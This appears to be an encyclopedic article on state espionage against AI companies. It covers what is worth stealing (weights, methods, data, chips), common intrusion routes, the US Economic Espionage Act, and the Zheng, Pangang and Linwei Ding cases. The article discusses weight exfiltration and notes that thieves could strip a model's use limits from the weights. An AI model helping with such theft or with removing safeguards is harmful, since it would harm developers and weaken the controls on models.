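# State espionage against AI companies and AI research

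## What states want from AI developers and how it can be taken

State espionage against AI companies is the secret collection of AI developers' confidential knowledge by a government or on its behalf. The obvious targets are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which train the most capable AI models. Their chip designers, data suppliers and university partners are also targets. China dominates the public record, but most public court files and agency statements come from the United States, where officials write mostly about China. Russia, Iran, North Korea and several Western states also belong in the record.

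Much of this knowledge consists of trade secrets, meaning information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Under US law, economic espionage is the theft of a trade secret by someone who intends or knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body that such a government substantially owns, controls, sponsors or directs. Technology transfer is a much broader term for any movement of know-how from one country or organisation to another, legal or not.

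### What there is to take

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, divided the secrets of AI development into finished models and the three inputs used to make them: algorithms, data and hardware. Toner is interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Her list could also include business plans and the people who know all of these secrets.

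A finished model is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, that it learned in training. Someone who copies the weights has enough to run the model. Toner puts the file for a leading model at several terabytes, so getting it out of a company's network is difficult but possible. A thief who succeeds gets the model's abilities without the research team, the months of work and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that produced them. In a letter, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) compared this to stealing a finished product instead of a blueprint. The thief could also remove the developer's limits on the model's use, since these are often in the weights, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026).

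A thief who has the file still needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, according to RAND (2024), an American research institute. An engineer might infer the architecture from the file. RAND estimated that running a model of that time for one user cost under half a cent for some 750 words. Serving a whole economy is much harder. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post, that Russia could not undercut OpenAI with a stolen model because it lacks the chips and the economies of scale. But a modest stock of chips would be enough for an intelligence service or a hacking unit.

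Banerjee gives two more reasons to doubt that stolen weights are very valuable. The weights reveal little about how the developer produced them, and a stolen copy soon loses its advantage if freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. Both reasons are weaker when the developer has not yet released the model, especially if the model can speed up AI research. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, made a similar point to a congressional commission about Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at finding software flaws. The public could not try Mythos at the time, so China would have had to steal it to learn what it could do. Lohn added that companies with such models hold backlogs of thousands of newly found flaws, which makes the companies even more attractive targets for a state that breaks into computers.

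According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed by December 2025. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently. Those models came from Meta and Mistral, and no one has shown that a state was responsible for either leak.

Stealing an unpublished method gives the thief no immediate capability, but may help them build better models for years. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites an estimate that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or cut it by a factor of about 2.8 each year. The study's example of a method worth stealing is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a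 model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained it before publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model they later trained.

A laboratory would need chips, data and engineers to use a stolen method. If it lacked these, it might sell the method to a better-equipped laboratory or use it to close a particular gap. The timing of the theft also matters, because some ideas give an advantage only for the few weeks until someone else develops them independently.

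Methods are easy to take because, as Toner notes, a single sentence from an internal document or chat can be enough. In 2023 an intruder entered OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology; Toner does not attribute the intrusion to a state. Companies now publish fewer of their methods, for commercial reasons, and probably neglect the security of methods more than that of weights, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

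Training code contains the full method, sometimes in tens of thousands of lines. It is harder to steal than an idea but spares the thief much of the work of filling in details. Code that fits one company's chips and internal tools may still need a good deal of rewriting to work elsewhere. Some know-how is not written down. Lohn gives the example of the lithography machine, which prints the finest circuits on chips. It is hard to build even with stolen drawings, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that exists in engineers' heads. He expects this protection to weaken as companies record their working knowledge digitally for AI agents to use.

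Developers scrape much of their training data from the public internet or buy it from vendors, and a foreign laboratory can often do the same. The data worth stealing is material that experts write to order, along with people's rankings of a model's answers. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* counts such expert data among the main sources of the American lead. One supplier, Mercor, recruits specialists in fields from medicine to literature, and its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Toner told the Senate that hackers had taken four terabytes of data from Mercor in April 2026, much of it probably usable for training. OODA Loop's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* says that Mercor confirmed a breach, but that reports of leaked customer datasets and project details were unconfirmed. A laboratory can also make training data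 by distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

Chip designs are of little use to a country that cannot manufacture the chips. Toner points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC runs the overwhelming majority of the factories that can make them. Data-centre designs, which specify how to power, cool and connect thousands of chips for one training run, help only a builder who already has the chips. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security firm CrowdStrike, told American lawmakers that the contest with China "all comes down to compute", according to New Kerala's *China's AI Chip Smuggling Threat Alarms US Lawmakers in Security Hearing*. If he is right, a country short of chips may gain most from stealing a method that needs fewer of them.

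A state can exploit stolen business plans without engineers. *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (Tromblay, 2025) describes the 2014 American indictment of five Chinese military officers. Prosecutors accused them of stealing, among other things, the solar company SolarWorld's correspondence with its lawyers in a trade dispute and the aluminium maker Alcoa's internal discussions of a partnership with a Chinese state firm. China's government called the charges fabricated. The equivalent information at an AI developer would be launch dates, chip orders, prices and negotiating positions, all of which quickly become outdated.

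Lohn describes China's incentives to acquire AI expertise, hardware and models as mixed. The government blocks American AI services and has held back purchases of American chips, probably in part because it fears depending on a supplier that could cut it off. In his view, Chinese developers compete for reach by offering free models that are good enough for most uses, while American developers pursue the highest capability whatever the cost. He is nonetheless certain that China is actively acquiring all three.

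### Routes in

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain a developer's methods, from exploiting unpatched software to looking over someone's shoulder on a train. Many intrusions begin with spear phishing, in which an attacker sends a particular person a deceptive message to obtain a login or install malicious software. Others go through a supplier. Mercor's attackers, for example, got in through LiteLLM, a free software component that many companies use. Insiders can instead misuse their authorised access.

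The study also grades attackers by their resources. A standard operation by a leading state service takes about a hundred specialists, a year and up to $10 million, and the top cyber powers can run more than a hundred of these annually. A top-priority operation may take a thousand specialists, several years and up to $1 billion. Attackers do not always need budgets of this size. The twenty experts consulted for the study worried most about human sources: bribed or blackmailed employees, job candidates planted by a rival, and staff who talk too much at conferences and parties. These are judgements about what is feasible rather than counts of actual incidents.

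### One secret, four stories

Suppose an engineer at a frontier AI developer in California knows an unpublished method that cuts training costs by a third. A year later, a laboratory in her home country is using the same method to train its models.

If an intelligence officer from that country, posing as a consultant, paid her to photograph the design documents, that is spying directed by a state. A Chinese officer might work for the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence and counter-intelligence service.

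Or perhaps nobody approached her, and she copied the documents and then offered the method in an application to a talent programme, a state scheme that gives money, posts or laboratories to experts who bring their skills from abroad. Officials would then benefit from a theft they did not order and may not know about.

The laboratory might also belong to a private company that wanted to sell a cheaper product and promised her twice her salary if she brought the files. This is ordinary commercial theft, and a neighboring company in California could have done the same.

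Reading published papers, hiring researchers and buying data are legal ways to acquire AI research, as long as the people hired keep their former employers' secrets. For example, a researcher might resign, take nothing with her and sign a normal contract abroad, where her new colleagues have already found most of the idea behind her former employer's method in two published papers and bought the data they needed from a vendor. If the method fits in one sentence, it can be hard for her to keep it secret and hard for anyone to check that she has.

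A laboratory that receives a stolen method can use it in the same way whether a state requested the theft or the thief acted on her own, so nobody can tell from its models which happened. That requires knowing who, if anyone, asked for the method, what the thief took and whom she meant to benefit. US law can treat her as an economic spy even if no official asked her for anything, provided she intended to benefit a foreign government. Proving that intention is difficult. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, over confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips, but in August a court acquitted him on the espionage counts.

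Political debate tends to conflate these cases. Cohen (2026), in *Practical Proposals to Address Intellectual Property Misappropriation from China*, objects that people say "IP theft" when they mean lawful competition or forced technology transfer. Cohen, a former attaché for the US patent office in Beijing, advised a commission that put losses from Chinese theft at $300 billion or more, but resigned because he thought the data were overstated and many of the complaints had nothing to do with intellectual property. Lyons (2026), of the 2430 Group, told the same Senate committee that American firms face an intelligence apparatus whose mission includes putting them out of business, rather than ordinary rivals.

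Tromblay cites what is probably the best support for Lyons, China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires Chinese organisations to assist intelligence work. The law is a good reason not to assume that a Chinese company could refuse a request, but it is not evidence that anyone made one in a given case, and Tromblay himself writes of insiders who stole "for patriotism or profit". NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses Chinese companies of acting "Likely with Chinese government awareness". Even if that is correct, it does not show that the government directed them.

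### The kinds of evidence

Court records are the most thoroughly tested evidence, because defence lawyers can challenge the documents and witnesses, but they cover only the few people who have been charged. Companies' incident reports describe many intrusions that never reach a court, but the company chooses what to disclose, and the attribution to a particular state or group often comes from the company itself or a security firm. Government plans, laws and recruitment notices show what a state wants and is willing to pay for, but they show little about how it got any particular thing.

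Records of investments and scientific publications are the easiest evidence to count, but most of the activity they record is legal. Intelligence agencies don't publish everything they know, so outsiders have to take much of what they publish on trust. Economic historians can measure how much earlier espionage campaigns benefited the countries that ran them, but those campaigns targeted other technologies. Comparisons of AI progress show how far one country's models trail another's, but a narrowing gap could result from theft, purchases, good research or any combination of these.

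## The law of economic espionage

The main American law against stealing technology for a foreign state is the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which created two crimes. Section 1831, headed *Economic espionage* in the U.S. Code, covers trade-secret theft for the benefit of a foreign state. Section 1832 covers trade-secret theft for anyone's commercial gain, including a domestic competitor's.

### What prosecutors have to prove

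To convict under section 1831, a jury must find that the defendant knowingly took information without permission, that it was a trade secret, and that the defendant knew it was proprietary. The jury must also find that the defendant intended or knew that the taking would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. Taking includes copying, photographing, downloading and sending, so the law can apply even if the owner still has the information. Knowingly buying or keeping a stolen secret is also an offense.

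Almost any business or technical information can qualify as a trade secret, but its owner must take reasonable steps to protect it. These include locked rooms, restricted access and confidentiality agreements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024). The information must also have actual or potential value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Courts disagree about how much of this the thief has to know. In 2009 a California court required proof that the defendant knew the information was a trade secret, but in 2023 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that knowing it was proprietary was enough.

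A foreign instrumentality is any organisation "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated by a foreign government". A ministry qualifies, and a company can too. "Sponsored" is probably the broadest of these terms, and much of the argument in later cases has been about how broadly it applies. A foreign agent is an officer, employee, proxy or other representative of a foreign government.

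| | Section 1831: economic espionage | Section 1832: theft of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | A foreign government, instrumentality or agent | Anyone except the owner, including the thief |
| Kind of benefit | Economic, strategic, tactical or reputational | Economic only |
| Intent or knowledge that the owner will suffer harm | Not required | Required |
| Link to interstate or foreign commerce | Not required | Required |
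| Maximum prison term | 15 years | 10 years |
| Usual maximum fine for an individual | $5 million | $250,000 |
| Usual maximum fine for an organisation | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

Someone who gives a trade secret to a foreign army laboratory without intending anyone to profit can be guilty under section 1831 but not under section 1832.

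Attempt and conspiracy carry the same maximum penalties as the completed crimes and are often easier to prove, because the information need not be a trade secret as long as the defendant believed it was. The Act applies to conduct abroad only if the offender is an American citizen, permanent resident or organisation, or if an act that furthered the crime took place in the United States.

### Zheng: no foreign sponsor needed

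Xiaoqing Zheng designed turbine seals for General Electric (GE) in New York State. In July 2018 GE's monitoring software recorded him encrypting 40 files and hiding them in a picture of a sunrise, which he emailed to himself. He and a nephew had set up a company in China to make turbine seals, and he also managed a second company. The two companies sought money from local governments and drafted agreements with two public universities and a state-owned engine institute.

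The prosecution did not have to show that any Chinese official had asked for the files. Zheng argued that the law required such proof, because "espionage" implies an operation that a government sponsors or coordinates. He cited a 1996 statement by the bill's Senate managers, which urged officials not to use section 1831 against foreign corporations without evidence of such an operation. Writing for the Second Circuit, another federal appeals court, Nardini (2024) rejected the argument in *United States v. Zheng*. Section 1831 mentions the foreign government only as the recipient of a benefit, and he read the Senate statement as advice to prosecutors about foreign companies with no real tie to a state. He wrote that under section 1831 "a volunteer spy is just as guilty" as one whom a government recruits.

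Zheng's wish to make money did not help him either, since a thief can intend to benefit both himself and a state. Nardini added that the jury could reasonably have treated Zheng's own companies as foreign instrumentalities, given the local officials' support and the companies' stated aim of serving national plans. The ruling does not make every subsidised Chinese start-up an instrumentality, because an appeals court has to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution, and another jury could disagree on similar facts.

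The verdict was also much narrower than the ruling. The jury convicted Zheng of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, acquitted him on four counts and could not agree on seven others. He received two years in prison, although the sentencing guidelines recommended more than five.

### Pangang: a state company on trial

Pangang Group, a steelmaker in Sichuan, was the first Chinese state-owned company charged under the Act. The case concerned titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint, plastics and paper. In the 1990s Chinese companies lacked a clean, efficient process for making the pigment. DuPont, an American chemical company, had one but would not sell or license it to them.

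As summarised in *United States v. Pangang Group* (Collins, 2021), the indictment alleged that Chinese officials tasked Walter Liew, a California businessman, with obtaining DuPont's process. Liew assembled a team that included former DuPont employees. He allegedly signed contracts worth about $28 million with Pangang companies between 1998 and 2011. Prosecutors also accused Pangang of arranging for hackers to break into DuPont's computers. Pangang and its three subsidiaries pleaded not guilty.

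A jury convicted Liew in 2014, and he received 15 years in prison. Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Affirms First Federal Criminal Jury Conviction for Economic Espionage* (2017) describes the verdict as the first of its kind. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit reversed a few counts and vacated the sentence, according to Devin's Digest's *Trade secrets case* (2017). The court also told the trial judge to examine rough notes by FBI agents that might have helped the defence. Liew's final sentence was 12 years.

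Prosecutors had added the Pangang companies to the case in 2012 but spent years trying to serve them with a summons. The rules of criminal procedure required prosecutors to mail a copy to an address in the United States, and the companies had none. The trial judge also ruled that delivering the papers to an American affiliate was not enough. Prosecutors proposed new rules, partly so that foreign organisations could not escape liability "through the simple expedient" of having no American address, as Courthouse News reported. After the change took effect in December 2016, prosecutors delivered the summonses to Pangang's American lawyers. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that the service was valid because the companies clearly knew about the summonses.

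The Pangang companies next claimed the immunity that foreign states have in American courts. Prosecutors had to connect the companies closely to the Chinese state to convict them of economic espionage as charged. For the purposes of their motion, the companies accepted that they were foreign instrumentalities and argued that this made them immune. The Ninth Circuit rejected the argument in 2021 because the immunity statute defines an instrumentality much more narrowly than the Economic Espionage Act does. A company qualifies for immunity only if it is an organ of the state or the state directly owns most of its shares, and the Pangang companies had not shown either.

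In 2023 the Supreme Court held, in a case about a Turkish state bank, that the immunity statute does not apply to criminal prosecutions, which left immunity in those cases to older, judge-made law. Collins (2025), in *USA v. Pangang Group Company, Ltd*, ruled that state ownership and control are not enough for immunity under that law, and that a company must also perform functions comparable to those of a government agency. He gave the example of the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which escaped an American subpoena in 1952 because it secured fuel for the British navy. A state-owned laboratory that built AI for an army would probably have a better claim to immunity than a pigment maker.

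The trial began on 7 July 2026. On 13 July the Justice Department asked the judge to dismiss the charges with prejudice, meaning it could not bring them again, and the judge agreed the same day. The government gave no reason (*DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, by the law firm Sidley). Former prosecutors called the move exceptionally rare (*DOJ's midtrial exit from Pangang case raises questions, former prosecutors say*, Daily Journal, 2026).

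One possible reason for the dismissal is that the government had disclosed FBI interview notes late, after saying that they did not exist. David Ryan, a lawyer quoted in Munger, Tolles & Olson's *David Ryan Quoted in MLex on DOJ's Midtrial Dismissal* (2026), called this "a pretty significant unforced error" but cautioned against linking it directly to the dismissal, because formal interview reports generally contain the substance of such notes. Pangang's lawyers, Quinn Emanuel (2026), attribute the dismissal to their cross-examination of the government's witnesses.

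The allegations against Pangang remain unproved. The appeals judges had to assume the indictment was true when considering a motion to dismiss, so their opinions are not evidence of what the companies did. Their rulings on service and immunity still bind trial courts in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California and its AI companies.

### One set of chip files, three beneficiaries

Suppose an engineer at an American company copies the design files for an unreleased AI chip to a private account, resigns and moves to China.

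If an employee steals files for his own start-up, section 1832 fits well. The law allows the thief to be the one who profits, and a business plan that targets his old employer's customers would help show he knew the theft would hurt it. Section 1831 requires proof that he also meant to benefit a foreign state, or knew that he would. Grant applications and sales pitches to public universities might provide that proof, as they did in Zheng's case. A slogan about making China strong in AI probably wouldn't be enough. The judge in Linwei Ding's case called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the state rather than himself, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025).

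If the engineer takes the files to a private firm that receives state subsidies, section 1832 still applies. For section 1831, prosecutors would need to show that the subsidies amount to sponsorship, or that he knew the government itself would benefit. A low tax rate open to every technology company is weak evidence of sponsorship, while a large state investment, with officials following the firm's progress, is much stronger. He would also have to know about the firm's connection to the state, and an engineer who has only met its recruiter may not know.

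If he takes the files to a state research institute, the beneficiary is easy to identify and section 1831 fits best. But prosecutors may lack proof that he had the institute in mind when he took them. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026) notes that timing, and even a defendant's ineptitude, can undermine proof of intent. If he copied the files in March and first heard of the institute in August, the copying alone is poor evidence of economic espionage. Sending them to the institute in August would be a separate offence under section 1831, which also covers sending. To prove it, prosecutors would need a record of the transfer, which may be on a server in China.

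### Other charges and other countries' laws

Prosecutors can avoid having to prove that information was a trade secret by charging someone with acting as an unregistered agent of a foreign government. They then have to prove that the person acted under that government's direction or control, which section 1831 does not require. In 2025 the attorney general limited some foreign-agent charges to conduct resembling traditional espionage, according to Particle.news' *Judge Dismisses Two Foreign Agent Counts*. That limit would still allow charges against an engineer who worked for an intelligence service.

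Export controls make it a crime to send certain goods or technology abroad without a licence, whether or not they are secret and no matter who benefits. Policy changes can complicate prosecutions. In a Houston case over alleged smuggling of Nvidia's AI chips, a judge ordered prosecutors to hand over White House communications about deals that allowed sales of advanced chips to vetted Chinese customers. He later withdrew the order, as Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026) reports.

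The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law in January 2023, directs the president to identify foreign people and companies that knowingly took part in, or benefited from, significant thefts of American trade secrets that threaten national security or the economy. The president must then impose sanctions, such as freezing assets or blocking exports, unless he grants a waiver. The sanctions require no trial, so they can reach people whom American police will never arrest, but the accusations are not tested before a jury.

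Britain's National Security Act 2023 is the closest counterpart to section 1831. It sets a maximum of 14 years in prison for obtaining or disclosing a trade secret without authority, either on behalf of a foreign power or to benefit one. Taiwan amended its own National Security Act in 2022 to set a sentence of 5 to 12 years for stealing trade secrets in listed core technologies for China or another foreign power. South Korea's industrial technology law depends on where the technology goes rather than on which government benefits, so a prosecutor would not have to decide whether the chip engineer's new employer was part of the Chinese state. The minimum sentence for leaking a listed national core technology abroad is three years, and since 2025 prosecutors have had to prove only that the offender knew it would be used abroad, not that this was the offender's purpose.

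### Why AI fits this law awkwardly

Model weights are the easiest AI material to protect under the Economic Espionage Act. Unless the developer releases them, they are secret and valuable, and nobody can memorise them, so a thief has to copy a file. Training methods are much harder to protect. A method stops being a trade secret once a laboratory publishes it, and an unpublished method may not qualify if rival developers already know it. In 2016 Congress changed the test from whether the public knew the information to whether other people who could profit from it knew it.

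The law is less clear when only one competitor knows the secret. In Liew's appeal, the defence argued that disclosure to a single competitor with no duty of confidentiality had ended DuPont's protection. *Trade Secrets May Retain Protections Despite Disclosure to Single Competitor* (2017) explains that the Ninth Circuit let the convictions stand, but decided only that omitting this rule from the jury instructions was not plain error.

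Researchers also carry methods in their heads. The Justice Department holds that memorising a trade secret can be theft, but that the Act does not stop people from using skills they developed lawfully. When an AI researcher has spent years learning which training settings work, it is hard to say how much of that knowledge is skill and how much is the employer's secret. The department's guidance, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, recommends looking for physical evidence of copying, partly to answer the defence that "great minds think alike".

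That defence may be true. AI laboratories often work on the same problems using the same published papers, and the Act's definition of improper means excludes independent creation and reverse engineering, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §1839*. Distillation raises a similar difficulty because asking a commercial model questions and training on its answers looks a lot like reverse engineering, although lying to get access could count as improper means.

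Prosecutors who charge a conspiracy, as in Zheng's case, don't have to prove that a method was actually secret. They still have to prove that the researcher believed it was, which is difficult if many people in the field were discussing it at a recent conference.

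## Criminal cases over AI and self-driving technology

The most detailed public account of how an insider copied an AI developer's secrets comes from the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who was convicted of theft but acquitted of economic espionage in 2026. Other American cases concern self-driving cars at Apple, chip files that allegedly went to Iran, and a recorder hidden in an OpenAI conference room.

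### What Ding copied

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. He helped make graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most developers use to train AI, run efficiently. The job gave him access to confidential documents about the chips, the machines that hold them and the software that coordinates them. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he sent such documents to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

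Ding copied material from Google's files into Apple Notes, a note-taking app on his work laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded those to his own Google Cloud account. Google monitored some transfers out of its network but did not notice these. A Google security manager told the jury that the cutting and pasting had removed the information identifying the documents as Google's, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

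Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents with about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. They based the charges on 105 of these, sorted into seven categories of trade secret. Three categories covered the tensor processing unit (TPU), an AI chip that Google designs for itself: its inner workings, the machines built around it, and the software that spreads work across many of them. Two covered Google's GPU machines and their software. The last two covered a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines, and its software.

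The documents explained how to make thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. None of the categories consisted of model weights or training methods.

### Two start-ups and a talent plan

Less than a month after the first upload, the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology emailed Ding about becoming its chief technology officer. Rongshu, a young company developing software to speed up AI on GPUs, offered him 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding spent five months in China from late October 2022 and joined meetings there to raise money for Rongshu. He did not tell Google about his involvement with the company. Prosecutors said he owned 20% of its stock, according to Courthouse News.

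By the end of May 2023 Ding was also running his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which he had founded with Rongshu's chief executive. Zhisuan planned to build software that assigns work to the chips in a large data centre, as Google's cluster management system does. Ding applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing investment firm that runs a training programme for start-ups. In November he gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of Zhisuan in return for capital.

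On 24 November 2023, Ding presented Zhisuan to investors at MiraclePlus's Demo Day in Beijing, which The Wire China (2026) calls the most important presentation of his life. He told them that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). Five days later, he sent a Zhisuan chat group a document that mentioned the team's experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

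Ding seems to have exaggerated his standing. An FBI agent testified that he had used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice-president whom he had listed as a reference, and had voice-changing software on his computer.

The documents that connect Zhisuan with the Chinese state date from late 2023. A presentation of 17 November cited national policies to promote AI. In December, Ding prepared an application to a Shanghai talent plan, writing that his product would give China computing infrastructure "on par with the international level". An internal memo of 14 December shows that Zhisuan meant to offer its services to government agencies and public universities.

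### How Google found out

On 2 December 2023 Ding, who was in China, uploaded more files to a second personal account, and this time Google noticed. On 8 December he told a company investigator that he had wanted evidence of his own work and did not intend to leave the company. He also signed a statement that he had deleted everything, but did not mention the thousand or more files he had uploaded earlier. On 14 December he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January. That month he also downloaded the earlier files from the cloud to his own computer.

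When Ding resigned on 26 December, Google did not know about the earlier uploads. It discovered them only after learning, around 29 December, that he had appeared in Beijing as chief executive of Zhisuan. Google then cut off his access and searched his network activity records. Camera footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office on three days when he was in China. Google restricts network access for staff who travel to China and looks for mismatches between badge records and logins, so the badge scans may have hidden where he was.

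The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight. Prosecutors indicted him for theft that March and added the espionage counts in February 2025. They charged only Ding, not his business partner or either company.

### The trial

Ding pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers argued first that the 105 documents were not trade secrets. One of them told the jury that being a bad employee was not a crime. More than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of the documents, although prosecutors had written in the indictment that Google restricted access to staff who needed it for their work. Some of the documents had no confidentiality notice, and Google had already disclosed some of the technology in patents. The defence compared the documents to single pieces of a puzzle, whose value came from the billions of dollars Google had spent on the rest.

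Prosecutors replied that the files would let a rival skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. An MIT computer scientist testified for the prosecution that the information was not public and was extremely valuable. A defence expert testified that nobody could reproduce Google's technology from the documents and that they had little value to competitors. Both may have been partly right. Detailed designs could save years for a large company that already makes AI chips, but a start-up with a few employees could not have built a Google data centre from them.

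The jury deliberated for three hours and found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts, seven of theft and seven of espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). In the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, an FBI official called this the first conviction for economic espionage over AI and said that Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government". The jury did not have to find that he had acted on the government's behalf to convict him of espionage.

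Ding's lawyers asked for an acquittal or a new trial. They also complained that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, but Judge Vince Chhabria rejected that claim in June.

### Two readings of Ding's intent

Prosecutors treated the copying and the start-ups as parts of one plan. One prosecutor argued in her closing speech that Ding was looking for work in China in the same period, and that he copied more documents when potential investors there wanted more technical detail (Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent*, 2026). By late 2023 he was promoting his relationships with Chinese state bodies. The Justice Department alleged that he wanted to help two state-controlled bodies by assisting with an AI supercomputer and developing custom chips with them. At a hearing in June, prosecutors argued that he could have had this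 plan in mind as early as May 2022, when the uploads began (Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*).

The defence denied that Ding had even a commercial motive. His lead lawyer, Grant Fondo, told the jury that Ding never used the files, passed them on or tried to sell them, and that any claim about what he meant to do with them was therefore speculation.

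Chhabria did not fully accept either account. On 29 June he upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). Fondo's point that Ding never used the files could not defeat that finding, because the law requires proof of a thief's intent but not of his success.

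On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts. He found no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding planned to give the secrets to anyone in it. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes Chhabria as finding the evidence suggested only that Ding "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" between September and December 2023.

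The dates were the main weakness in the prosecution's case. Every document prosecutors cited in the indictment to show that Ding intended to help the Chinese state comes from November or December 2023, but all fourteen counts cover a period that ended on 17 April 2023. At a hearing in May, Chhabria called it "too great a leap" to infer from Ding's contacts in November what he had wanted the previous spring.

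Prosecutors tried to close this gap by pointing to December 2023, when Ding downloaded the files to his own computer while applying to the talent plan. Chhabria doubted that moving files Ding had already stolen could count as stealing them again, and said prosecutors had not presented the downloads to the jury as theft. Ding still had the files that December, so a charge of possessing stolen secrets then might have matched the evidence of intent better, but prosecutors had charged possession only for the earlier period.

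The judge's reading is more convincing. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the prosecution's account depends on Ding having thought of state customers at least seven months before they appear in the documents in the indictment. He may have had them in mind from the start, since he was building a business in a country whose government was promoting AI infrastructure.

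The acquittal does not establish that selling stolen technology to a state body is always ordinary theft. In 2025 Chhabria let the espionage counts go to trial largely because he thought the memo about offering services to public bodies could show the necessary intent. His remark in August about making money off the government suggests that he had become more sceptical of that argument too. Prosecutors failed to prove even that Ding meant or expected to benefit China's government. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* describes the ruling as a failure to prove the larger claim that he was working for China.

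### Sentence, appeal and sanctions

On 1 September 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives Ding's fine as $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026), citing Reuters, gives it as $25,000.

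Judges have given similar sentences in other technology theft cases in northern California. Peter Kim, a former engineer at the chip company Broadcom, received eight months in prison after he took trade secrets and consulted them while working for a Chinese start-up, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*. Kim had pleaded guilty, which usually shortens a sentence, whereas Ding went to trial.

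Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can also appeal when a judge acquits a defendant after a guilty verdict, because an appeals court could restore the verdict without a second trial. They would have to show that a rational jury could have found the intent that Chhabria found lacking.

On 19 October the State Department used the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act to sanction Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment partnerships connected with MiraclePlus (VOA Chinese, 2026). Americans may no longer invest in the five organisations or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, but their assets are not frozen. The sanctions probably matter more to MiraclePlus, which finances many start-ups, than to Zhisuan. China's government reacted angrily and threatened to respond,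 according to an Israeli news report (כיכר השבת, *ארה"ב זועמת*, 2026).

The sanctions are not further evidence that Ding worked for the Chinese state, because the law behind them does not require a link to a government. Prosecutors also did not allege in the indictment that MiraclePlus knew about the stolen files when it invested in his company.

### Self-driving cars

Before the recent boom in language models, the best-known criminal cases over AI concerned self-driving cars, which use AI to interpret data from cameras and other sensors. Prosecutors charged three former Apple engineers with stealing trade secrets from the company's car project, but did not charge any of them with economic espionage.

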